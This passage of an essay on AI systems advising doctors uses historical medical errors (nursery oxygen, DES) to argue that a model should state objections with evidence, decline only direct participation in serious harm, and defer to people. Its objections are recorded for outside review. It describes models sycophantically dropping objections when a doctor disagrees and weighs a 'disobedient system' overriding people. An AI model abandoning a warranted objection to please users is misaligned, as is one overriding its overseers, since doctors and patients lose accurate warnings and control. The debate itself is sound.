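The system should still point out the error, which no one else has noticed. If it drafts the oxygen orders without comment, the doctors will probably assume that it sees no problem and become more confident, making the error harder to correct.

Stating an objection takes little effort, and people can ignore it if it is wrong. But they may start ignoring every objection if too many are false alarms, so the model should explain its evidence, state how confident it is and suggest a way to check. In the nursery case, it could cite the different rates of blindness in Melbourne's hospitals and propose a randomized trial.

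Declining is appropriate when the model would otherwise take a direct part in serious harm and refusing would not itself put someone in danger. Refusing may not prevent the harm, because a user can often get the same thing from another system, just as patients whose doctors refused to prescribe DES in the 1950s could ask another doctor. The patient may also need some version of the treatment. Refusing all oxygen orders would have been reckless, because some of the babies needed oxygen to survive. The system could have declined to order it as a routine precaution while still drafting orders for babies who were struggling to breathe.

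Current models may not object reliably. OpenAI's Spec tells models not to say what they think people want to hear, but Constantin reports that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A model that gives way as easily as some that Jiang and colleagues tested would probably drop its objection to the oxygen as soon as a doctor disagreed. It may not even object in the first place, because it learned partly from what people wrote and from answers they rated highly.

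The people who hear the objection share the mistaken belief and may keep it, as Olive and George Smith did after the Chicago trial of DES. Lenz succeeded partly because he could take his evidence past the manufacturer to state health officials. An AI system's objections are also more likely to matter if they reach someone besides the user who rejected them. With users' permission, a developer could record these objections, look for advice that repeatedly draws them, and have outside researchers test a sample of that advice. This would not require the model to disobey anyone.

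Deferring to people would still sometimes lead to death or blindness. If the doctors had read the system's warning and dismissed it, babies would have gone blind when a disobedient system might have saved their sight. That is a reason to make sure someone investigates serious objections quickly. It is a good argument for letting a model override people only if they can tell, before it acts, that its judgment in such cases is better than theirs.
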